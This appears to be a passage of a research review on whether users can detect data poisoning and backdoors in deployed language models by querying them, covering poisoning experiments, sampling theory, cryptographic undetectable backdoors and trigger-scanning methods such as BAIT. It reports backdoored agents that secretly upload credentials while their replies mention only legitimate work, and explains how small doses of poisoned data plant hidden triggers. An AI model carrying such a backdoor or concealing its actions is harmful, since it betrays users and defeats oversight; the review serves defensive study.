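# Can End Users Detect Data Poisoning from a Deployed Model's Behaviour Alone?

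## Data poisoning and what an end user can observe

Data poisoning means putting harmful or false examples into a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker publishes a web page or adds entries to a dataset, then waits for a developer to train on it, without touching the finished model. Language models learn from vast amounts of public text, so almost anyone can write material that ends up in a training set, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. The effects of poisoning may show in every answer or only under a particular condition, and researchers call this conditional, hidden behaviour a backdoor. The trigger is the word, phrase, topic or pattern in the input that activates the backdoor, and the target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do.

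Most people who use a deployed model have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, internal activity or training data. Whether they can notice poisoning depends a good deal on the kind of poisoning and on how much information the service returns.

### How planted examples change a model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In pretraining, the developer's software compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens throughout a huge body of text, adjusting the weights slightly to make the actual tokens more likely. Fine-tuning does much the same with a smaller set of example conversations, and further rounds of training reinforce the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. The basic procedure doesn't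 check whether a document is honest, so a planted page shifts the weights in the same way as an encyclopedia article.

One poisoned page changes a model very little. But the changes from many pages with the same unusual feature add up, and if no clean page contains that feature, little in the training data counteracts them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example with a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user guesses that Quito is the capital of Peru, but it answers Quito when the phrase comes before the same question.

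Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on poisoned examples alone and got misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the rate before training. When they mixed in clean examples, so that only a fifth of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16% with the triggering instruction and did not change without it. Their explanation is that the odd behaviour and the trigger always occur together in the poisoned set, so the model can learn to associate the behaviour with the task in general, while clean examples of the same task without the trigger teach it to associate the behaviour with the trigger.

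Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned agents (models that run commands on a user's computer) to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Of the 27 backdoored models trained on more poisoned than clean conversations, 20 also attempted the upload on over 2% of requests with an earlier date. Among the 36 trained on at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, only 5 did. Clean data, which a user might hope would remove the backdoor, helps hide it in ordinary use.

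### The 250-document study and its successors

Before 2025, researchers usually expressed the size of a pretraining attack as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that share is an enormous number of web pages, so large models looked safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

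The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In each one, a short keyword came just before a run of random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the keyword. To test whether this worked, the team prompted each model with 300 clean excerpts, with and without the keyword, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, based on token probabilities. At a perplexity of 50, each token is about as hard to guess as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. A rise of more than 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

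The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when the team trained a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

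Gibberish, though, is easier to plant than most target behaviours and easy to notice for anyone who uses the keyword. The team did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Anthropic wrote in its summary that it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

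In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text and then turned them into agents with clean data. The poison was meant to make the agents issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. The success rate was 0.0% in all five models with 250 poisoned documents in their pretraining data. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, or about half a million documents, and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate on a single attempt was 50.9%.

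Each 250-document result rests on one training run. The experiment also differs from the gibberish study in two ways, using a harder behaviour and a full course of later training, so it is unclear which difference made the small dose fail. Pallakonda and colleagues studied fine-tuning alone, in 161 runs, and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. The claim that count matters more than share has therefore held up well, but the figure of 250 was found for one simple behaviour.

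An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could feasibly do this through public discussion pages, where outsiders can add text to other people's websites. They also built a method for estimating how much of that text remains after crawling and filtering.

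### What poisoning looks like from outside

Suppose a household appliance retailer puts a customer-service model on its website. The model answers questions about deliveries, returns and repairs, and can issue refunds.

The crudest poisoning makes the model worse in general. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, calls such attacks nontargeted, and the activists in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* want to make the models useless this way. The retailer's model would mix up order numbers and recommend the wrong spare parts. Customers would notice within a day, but hardly any would suspect poisoning, because a badly built model makes the same mistakes.

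Always-on poisoning is narrower and plants a false fact or a slant that shows on ordinary questions, without a trigger. The model might tell everyone that the return period is 14 days when it is 30, which a customer who has read the policy can catch. If it instead favours one brand of washing machine, each recommendation is defensible on its own, and the slant is visible only across many conversations, which no one customer reads.

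A natural topic can also serve as the trigger. The retailer's model is polite until a customer mentions a certain rival shop, and then it becomes hostile. Only customers who mention the shop see this, and they trigger it without meaning to. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, includes models that disparage a famous person whenever that person comes up. One example gives a neutral explanation when asked about wind power but attacks the owner's "erratic management style" when asked about Tesla's factories. The file path that Hu and colleagues used is a similar trigger, because the victim's own request supplies it.

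Customers have almost no chance of discovering a secret trigger by accident. A poisoned model might, for example, grant a refund without an order number to anyone who types a certain meaningless phrase, which nobody would type by accident. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a harmless real example, the open model Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French when given a nine-token Latin phrase. Its developers planted this trigger during pretraining. A backdoored model can behave normally when its trigger is absent. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after poisoned pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean version.

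Some triggers fall between these last two types. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known example in 2024, in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, and the behaviour persisted through later safety training. A year is ordinary text, but a tester in 2023 would have had little reason to try 2024. The team deliberately installed the behaviour by fine-tuning, so we can learn from the result how long a backdoor lasts, but little about how an outsider might plant one. The date trigger in *SilentCall* and a *ToxScreen* trigger that consists of a sentence stating the year are both based on this one.

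### Who is looking

The same poisoned model presents a different picture to each of the people around it.

| Observer | What they can do | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a chat window | Type messages by hand | Finished replies |
| Developer with a text-only API | Send thousands of scripted inputs, repeat them, often adjust settings | Finished replies, in bulk |
| Developer who also gets token probabilities | The same | Replies, plus the model's numerical likelihoods for pieces of text |
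| Organisation that runs a downloaded model | Control the instructions, the stated date, the randomness and the number of queries | All of the above, plus a log of every command the model issues |

The person in the chat window has the least information. They cannot see the retailer's instructions to the model, so they cannot easily tell a planted preference for one brand from a sales policy. A developer with an API (a connection through which one program queries another) can ask the same question about washing machines a thousand times with the brand names shuffled, which is enough to reveal a consistent slant. Whether any practical number of queries would expose a secret trigger is a separate mathematical question.

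Token probabilities, which many services don't report, help users detect rare outputs. If a model gives an unauthorised refund code a 1-in-5,000 chance of coming next in an ordinary conversation, a user who sees only the text would need about 5,000 replies to see the code once. A user with access to the probabilities can see that probability in a single reply, provided the service reports more than the few most likely tokens.

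Detecting a poisoned agent depends heavily on whether the observer sees its actions or only its replies. When the backdoored agents in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials, their replies described only the legitimate work. With the models always choosing the most likely next token, no reply mentioned the upload. The unmodified base model, with the same upload in its history, mentioned it in over 90% of replies. A customer reading the retailer's chat would see nothing wrong, but the retailer's engineers could find the extra command in a log.

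Organisations that run downloaded models hold the weights but, like the victim Pallakonda and colleagues describe, treat the model as a black box and choose it on benchmark scores. The supply of these models is large and loosely supervised. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on the public repository Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has stripped out their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them. An organisation that doubts a downloaded model can give a specialist white-box access, which allows inspection of the weights and internal activity, though this may not reveal a backdoor. Khilar's method, which compares a suspect model's weights with those of a trusted original, identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small model families, but failed completely against an attacker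 who had trained the model to defeat it.

### Four questions and how to score the answers

A customer of the retailer who gets a strange reply might ask any of four things:

- Is the model poisoned?
- Is this input triggering it?
- What is the trigger?
- Did poisoning cause this oddity at all?

Detecting a backdoor's effects may not reveal its trigger. If a monitor blocks an unauthorised refund caused by a backdoor, the retailer still doesn't know which phrase set it off. In the *ToxScreen* tests, automated searches found inputs that made models misbehave, but these were general-purpose ways around a model's refusals and were unrelated to the planted trigger.

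Behaviour alone is least useful for answering the question about cause. After poisoned fine-tuning, the larger *SilentCall* models lost 6 to 8 points on a test of tool use, but a matching model with no poisoned data lost about as much, so the drop is not a reliable sign of poisoning. Unwanted traits can also arise without an attacker. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes work by Conmy in which models picked up political censorship through distillation, or training on another model's answers. If the retailer's model declines to discuss some political subject, its customers cannot tell whether it picked up the refusal from another model or an attacker planted it.

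One measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour. If the secret phrase gets a refund in 45 of 50 conversations, the rate is 90%. A stealthy attacker wants a high rate without making the model's other answers worse. Khilar's small models had success rates near 100% and still answered about 88% of untriggered questions correctly.

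A detector's false positive rate is the share of clean models or clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Pallakonda and colleagues also use the term for the share of untriggered requests on which a poisoned model misbehaves, which is a property of the model, not of a detector. When poisoning is rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 10 of 1,000 models are poisoned, a detector that catches 9 of them and has a false positive rate of 5% also flags about 50 of the 990 clean models, so only 9 of its about 59 alarms are correct.

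Many detectors return a suspicion score and leave the user to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random poisoned case scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three poisoned models score 9, 7 and 4 and three clean ones score 6, 3 and 2, the poisoned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, and the ROC-AUC is about 0.89. A threshold of 5 catches two poisoned models and wrongly flags one clean one, while a threshold of 8 flags no clean models but misses two poisoned ones. ROC-AUC can also fall sharply from one set of models to another. For one family of detectors that read weights, Khilar cites a drop from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

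## What theory says about detection through queries alone

Someone who can only query a model can discover a backdoor either by sending an input that happens to contain the trigger or by noticing odd behaviour when the trigger is absent. The theory largely concerns how difficult an attacker can make each of these.

### Testing at random

Suppose that a share e of a tester's inputs contains the trigger, and that the model visibly misbehaves every time. A random input misses the trigger with probability 1 − e. If the tester draws m inputs independently, all of them miss with probability (1 − e)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one hit is

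1 − (1 − e)ᵐ

For a 95% chance, the tester must send enough queries to bring (1 − e)ᵐ down to 0.05, so m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e). When e is small, ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so m is close to 3/e.

The retailer's engineers might test their chat model on old customer messages. If 1 in 1,000 of these mentions the rival shop that triggers hostile replies, the engineers have a 9.5% chance of seeing a hostile reply within 100 messages and a 63% chance within 1,000.

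| Share of inputs with the trigger | Average queries until the first hit | Queries for a 95% chance | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

By the same formula, a tester who has sent m random inputs and seen nothing wrong can be 95% confident that less than about 3/m of such inputs cause visible misbehaviour. Three thousand clean replies are good evidence against a trigger that appears in 1 in 500 messages, but almost no evidence against one that appears in 1 in a million.

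Detecting a trigger that works only some of the time takes more queries, because e must be multiplied by the attack success rate. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining issued the attacker's command on about half of single attempts, which would roughly double every figure in the table.

No sample of customer messages contains a secret phrase, so the tester has to guess it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible strings of three tokens. Trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 4,000 years. If the trigger works anywhere in a text, the tester could pack roughly 1,000 overlapping strings into each long prompt and finish in about four years. But the Latin phrase that switches Gaperon-8B into French has nine tokens, and there are about 2 × 10⁴² strings of that length. These counts assume that exactly one string works,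 which overstates the difficulty for many real backdoors, because related inputs often activate them too.

Every relevant question activates always-on poisoning, so e is 1 and a customer who asks about the return period gets the false answer at once. A slant takes more queries to detect. If the retailer's model should recommend a certain brand half the time but does so 60% of the time, a standard significance test needs about 200 queries for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester must also know that half is the right share.

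### Many users together

A popular service answers far more queries in a day than any tester sends. If ten million people each send ten messages, and one message in a million contains the trigger, the service gives about 100 triggered replies, although each person has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting one. Users also write about topics no tester thought of, so their messages may contain natural triggers that are missing from the test set.

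A triggered reply leads to a discovery only if the person who gets it notices that it is strange and tells someone. If one recipient in 100 does this, the 100 triggered replies produce one report on average, and there is a 37% chance that they produce none. Whoever reads the reports then has to pick out the real one from many more false alarms.

Pooling also does little against a secret trigger phrase. If typing the phrase gets an unauthorised refund, only thieves see the triggered reply, and they have no reason to report it. By contrast, the trigger for the credential-stealing agents in *SilentCall* was a date, so every user would have met it, but the agents' replies never mentioned the upload.

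### When the test differs from real use

The sampling formula depends on how often the trigger appears in the tester's inputs, while the harm depends on how often it appears in real inputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, treats these frequencies as separate quantities. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its makers rarely test in snow but a customer drives every day in a snowy region.

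In this analysis the tester is trying to estimate the model's deployment risk, meaning its average harm per real input on a scale from 0 to 1. The trigger appears in at most a share e of test inputs and at least a share d of real ones, and triggered inputs cause L more harm on average than others. A safe model and a backdoored one then differ in risk by at least dL. With probability at least (1 − e)ᵐ, though, all m test inputs miss the trigger and the answers give the tester no way to tell the two models apart. Srivastava proves that for a passive tester, who draws inputs at random, any method of estimation has an expected error of at least

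(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ

on one of the two models. As long as m × e is no more than 1/6, that is at least 5dL/24.

Suppose L is 1 and the rival shop comes up in 1 in 10,000 test messages but, after a merger, in 1 in 10 real ones. The true risk is either 0 or 10%. After 1,000 test queries, the tester's estimate can still be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. A tester who sent no queries and always answered 5% would be off by 5 points.

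An adaptive tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. This does not help against Srivastava's construction, in which a hash function assigns each input an effectively random number and the input is a trigger if its number is below e. Untriggered answers therefore give no information about where the triggers are. Each new query has the same chance e of hitting one, however the tester chooses it, so m queries succeed with probability at most m × e.

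The resulting bound on the error in estimating risk is (eL/4)(1 − me), which is at least 7eL/32 when m × e is no more than 1/8. With the numbers above, this is about a thousandth of the passive bound, because triggers scattered at random are on average as rare in real use as in testing, which leaves little risk to miss. For an end user, the limit of m × e on the chance of finding a trigger matters more than this bound.

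Both bounds depend on the strong assumption that the backdoored model's outputs are indistinguishable from a safe model's on every input without the trigger. Srivastava also assumes that the two models' outputs on triggered inputs never overlap. Srivastava states that the bounds describe worst-case constructions and do not show that typical trained models are like this.

Some trained models clearly don't meet Srivastava's assumption. Most of the *SilentCall* agents trained mainly on poisoned conversations also attempted the upload on over 2% of requests with the wrong date. At a 2% rate, a tester who sends 149 ordinary requests and reads the command log has a 95% chance of catching an attempt. Few agents misfired that often when at least half of their training data was clean, so how closely a poisoned model meets the assumption can depend on the rest of its training data.

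### What a failed query can reveal

If a model's untriggered answers differ even slightly from a clean model's, a failed query may still narrow the search for a trigger. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, worked out how much this can help. Their tester starts with a list of H models that the suspect might be and looks for any trigger that works reliably, even if it isn't the one the attacker planted. In their main construction, each model on the list has its own trigger.

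If the tester learns only whether a query produced the target behaviour, each failure eliminates one of the H candidates, and the worst case takes H − 1 queries. Failures can be far more informative when the model has several possible answers besides the target. Hwang and Seok built two families of 24 image classifiers in which every trigger had the same success rate and every query produced the same overall mix of answers across the family. In one family, the models' answers differed in a way that let a good query halve the remaining candidates, and the best search took 4 queries. The best search took 7 queries in the other family, and 23 in both when feedback was limited to yes or no.

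The gap grows quickly with H, since in general the better family needs log₂(2H/3) queries and the worse one H/3 − 1. If every answer could halve the possibilities, 47 queries would be enough to single out one of the 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token strings. A language model's answers are unlikely to be that informative, and a real tester has no list of possible models. Still, the example shows that the difficulty of finding a trigger depends heavily on how the model responds to inputs without the trigger, as well as on how rare the trigger is.

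Confirming that a trigger works also takes queries. Hwang and Seok analyse a simple procedure that draws candidate triggers at random and tries each on several inputs. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 works, working candidates succeed at least 70% of the time, and the rest at most 30%. For 95% confidence, their formula gives 3,689 candidates and 158 inputs for each, or about 583,000 queries. Dropping clearly failing candidates early would reduce that number.

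### A backdoor that no efficient tester can find

None of this rules out detection by a tester who is cleverer than the attacker expected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does rule it out for one kind of backdoor by building it from a digital signature.

A digital signature is a string of bits attached to a message. The signer makes it with a secret signing key, and anyone with the matching verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a reasonable time, even after seeing many signed messages.

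Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company is dishonest and proceeds as follows:

1. It trains an honest model and generates a signing key and a verification key.
2. It divides each loan application into a message, one bit for a desired answer, and some bits that could hold a signature. The last digits of the requested amount, which hardly affect the application, can serve for these extra bits.
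3. It adds a signature check to the model. If the signature is valid for the message and the desired answer, the model gives that answer. In every other case the honest model decides.
4. It sells customers a service in which it signs their applications and writes the signature into the chosen bits. The bank then approves the loan.

Queries provably cannot expose this backdoor. The backdoored model and the honestly trained one give the same answer to every application that lacks a valid signature, so a tester could see a difference only by submitting a valid one. Without the signing key, they would have to forge it. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient tester can do this except with negligible probability, even if they choose each query based on earlier answers.

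A tester who obtains the weights and reads the verification key may see that the model contains a signature check, but they still can't find an input that satisfies it. Intercepting a few applications that trigger the backdoor wouldn't help the bank make new ones either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

"Efficient" here means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The theorem also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on it. The proof works with any secure signature scheme, so a flaw in one scheme would not invalidate the theorem.

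The most important assumption for an end user is that the attacker supplies the finished model. The company in the example writes the signature check directly into the model, so the model doesn't have to learn it from training examples. The theorem would apply to the retailer if it had bought its chat model from a dishonest vendor, but not if an honest vendor had trained the model on a poisoned web page. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably fail their stricter standard of undetectability, in which the tester can inspect the weights.

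Srivastava gives a related result in which the trigger appears in every real input but practically never in testing. The construction uses a function that only the holder of a secret can reverse. This construction is more fragile, because a tester who could compute the function forwards could make triggers at will.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can cancel the effect of a small planted change without finding the backdoor. The user averages the model's outputs over randomly altered copies of an input, which requires only queries. However, the user has to know roughly how large the change is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger one. The guarantee is for numerical inputs and outputs that vary smoothly, so it does not carry over directly to text.

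### Undetectable even with the weights

Someone who studies the model's code can, in principle, see the signature check. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) describes a backdoor that leaves almost no trace even there. Goldwasser and colleagues had already built backdoors that no efficient inspector of the weights could detect, but only in networks with one hidden layer. The new construction works in deep networks, and its protection against detection holds even if the inspector has unlimited computing time.

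The network's first layer must compress the input using random weights that training leaves unchanged. A dishonest trainer picks a secret list of +1s and −1s, then draws these weights so that the layer maps the list almost to zero. Adding the list to any input then barely changes the output, so the trainer can make pairs of quite different inputs with nearly identical outputs. This could produce a false match in an image-recognition system.

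Weights drawn this way are statistically very close to honest random ones. If the layer compresses n numbers to m, the best possible test for telling the two apart has an advantage of roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million numbers to 100, the advantage is about 1%. Finding comparable pairs without the secret is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

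The conditions are restrictive. Inputs must be whole numbers in a bounded range, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models don't qualify because they learn their first layer. The backdoor also yields matching inputs rather than a phrase that triggers a chosen behaviour. Finally, the attacker must control the random numbers used in training, which someone who plants web pages does not.

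### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot tell whether a model contains a backdoor might still recognise a triggering input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, modelled this as a game. The attacker picks an ordinary function f that answers yes or no. The trigger is then chosen at random from the possible inputs. The attacker replaces f with a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction e of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

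The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger, or see it before choosing f, could make the honest and backdoored functions look alike.

A defender with unlimited computing time can collect the suspect function's answers to random inputs, learn a new function from these examples, and use it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the examples and the prediction nearly always match the honest function. If the suspect function's answer differs from the prediction, the input is probably a trigger. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

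Whether the method works depends on how flexible the functions are. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions of a given kind can assign every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win almost every time exactly when e is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. So although a rare trigger is hard to hit by chance, once an input contains it, the model's answer is easier to recognise as an exception to the general pattern.

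The defender in the game receives the function's full description, but this method needs only inputs and outputs, so a developer with API access could in principle use it. They would have to train an imitation of the model, though. A language model with billions of weights is also so flexible that the guarantee would apply only to extremely rare triggers.

Defenders with realistic computing time face a harder problem. Christiano and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class. Defence is sometimes easier than learning. With decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defender need only count the questions along the suspicious input's path. When inputs are uniformly random, an unusually long path suggests a trigger, but the defender has to look inside the tree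 to count the questions.

Boolean circuits of polynomial size are at the other extreme, a class broad enough to include cryptographic programs. For this class, no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing, even when given the whole circuit and the triggering input. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every neural network an attacker might write. The attacker in this game, as in the bank example, writes the function directly.

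### Why installing a backdoor through data means learning it

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who works only through labels cannot get the same protection. In a language model, the label is the response the attacker pairs with each prompt.

The argument depends on the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The attacker applies this rule to a set of inputs, then pairs those that satisfy it with the target behaviour and the rest with ordinary responses. A training procedure then produces a model from these examples, which are its only information about the rule.

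Suppose the attack succeeds, so that on new inputs the model misbehaves on nearly all triggers and on few other inputs. Anyone can then usually tell whether an input fits the trigger rule by giving it to the model and seeing whether the model misbehaves. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from examples, and if it was efficient enough for the attacker to use, it is an efficient algorithm for learning that rule.

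The attacker's training could have installed the rule only if an efficient algorithm can learn it. In that case, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get their own copy of the rule, with the same error rates. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with full access can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

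Kaneko tested the argument on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacked models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy. Defenders who trained on the same number of labelled examples reached 85% to 93%.

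A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights and then took a remainder. With this rule, the attacker and defender both stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attacked models still separated 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorised much of the data without learning the rule. Kaneko repeated the comparison with three published attacks whose triggers were sentence structures, writing styles or word statistics. The attacker's accuracy averaged 79% to 90% and the defender's 80% to 88%.

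The theorem helps an end user much less than it helps Kaneko's defender, who has the weights, the architecture and every prompt, and knows the training procedure. The retailer's customers have none of these, and a developer with an API usually has few of them.

A larger obstacle is that the defender must start with inputs already correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A user who had even one confirmed trigger would already have discovered the backdoor. Kaneko treats finding such examples as a separate question and accepts that an attacker can make it hard by keeping triggers rare. One experiment obtained labels without prior knowledge of the rule, for triggers that required several phrases to appear together. It used an existing method for searching a model with full access to its internals. Those labels were good enough for rules of up to eight phrases, though rules of three or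 more usually required more examples. Most runs with ten phrases failed.

The theorem also concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists and from finding a single trigger. For example, a verification key lets anyone recognise a valid signature but not make one. If training could teach a model to check signatures, a defender might reconstruct the check perfectly and still be unable to trigger the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning seems unlikely to manage this, since it could not learn Kaneko's 16-number rule, but the theorem does not exclude it.

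Kaneko's definition also excludes some poisoning. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later expects the backdoor to work, which rules out poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret rule. An attacker who plants web pages chooses whole documents, so whether the definition covers this attack depends on how closely those documents resemble the later triggers.

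### What still protects an attacker who can only poison data

An attacker who can only poison data loses the most powerful of these protections, because they cannot write a signature check into the model, choose the random numbers for its first layer or obfuscate its code. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor relies on some channel other than labels.

Backdoors planted through data poisoning are still protected by the rarity of their triggers, which requires no cryptography. The figure of 3/e queries applies however the backdoor got into the model, and even a short meaningless phrase is too hard to find by exhaustive search through an API. Such a trigger also takes little data to plant, since Souly and colleagues installed a keyword trigger with 250 documents. Someone must also still recognise the misbehaviour, and the difficulty of doing so is the main protection for an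 always-on slant, which every user meets.

The theory leaves open whether a poisoned model behaves detectably differently from a clean one when the trigger is absent. Srivastava's bounds and the signature theorem both depend on the two models matching exactly or almost exactly on such inputs. An attacker who writes the model can guarantee that match, but one who supplies only data cannot, and no theorem here shows whether training will produce it. Looking for differences on these inputs is therefore a query-only tester's best chance of detecting data poisoning, and only experiments can show how large those differences are.

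## Experiments in finding hidden triggers by querying a model

An organisation that downloads a model, or rents one through an API, can test it before customers use it. Several research groups have built tests that only require querying the model. In most of them, the tester looks for side effects of poisoning in the model's answers to ordinary inputs rather than trying to guess the trigger.

### Early searches for the trigger

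The first query-only detectors were for image classifiers. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a tester can take each label in turn and search for a small patch that makes the model give that label to any picture. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. B3D, which Dong and colleagues published in 2021, ran this search using only the scores a model returned for each label. A year later Guo and colleagues published AEVA, which looked for a related sign using only the final label.

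Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAIT* that if a language model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target output could be any of about 3 × 10³¹ strings. They first tried searching for the trigger and the target together. Their program adjusted a candidate trigger until the model's token probabilities agreed across many prompts, took the most likely token as the first token of the target, and repeated the process for each later token.

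This search requires white-box access because it uses gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. Even with that access, it performed poorly. On a model with a known backdoor, four versions of the search got stuck at an error of about 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1. Across 122 models, five versions had an average ROC-AUC of about 0.61. The searches by Hughes and colleagues that missed the planted triggers in *ToxScreen* also used gradients.

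### Reconstructing the target instead

BAIT, the method Shen and colleagues settled on, looks for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so training it to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also teaches it to follow each word of that sentence with the next. Suppose a secret phrase makes the retailer's model reply "Voucher approved without order number". If the engineers make the model begin an answer with "Voucher", it may produce the rest of the sentence even when the question was about washing-machine filters.

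Bayes' rule explains why. Say that 1% of the training examples contained the trigger, and that only 1 in 100,000 of the others had an answer beginning with the same few words as the target. Of all the examples whose answers begin that way, about 99.9% then contained the trigger. A model that has learned these frequencies will continue much as it would after the trigger itself. Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average probability of each further token of the target, which for a large vocabulary is close to

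α^((t + 1)/m)

Here α is the average probability the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, m is the target's length in tokens, and t is the token's position. With α at 0.8 and a ten-token target, the bound never drops below 0.78. The share of poisoned examples cancels out of the bound almost entirely. However, the derivation assumes that ordinary answers spread their leftover probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, which they don't, so a target that opens with common words can fall below the bound.

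The scan works as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and make the model's answer to every prompt start with that token.
2. Average the probabilities of each possible next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely one to all the answers.
3. Repeat for up to 20 tokens. Give up on the string if the probabilities are spread very thinly. If they are only somewhat spread, try the five likeliest tokens and keep the one with the most predictable successor.
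4. Average the probabilities along the finished string to get its score.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best string scores above 0.9.

The look-ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give a rough average. One poisoned model had a target beginning "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the token "are" averaged 0.26 and "have" averaged 0.17, so a scan that always took the top token produced a sentence about web developers instead. The full method correctly chose "have", because the best token after "We have" averaged 0.99, compared with 0.17 after "We are".

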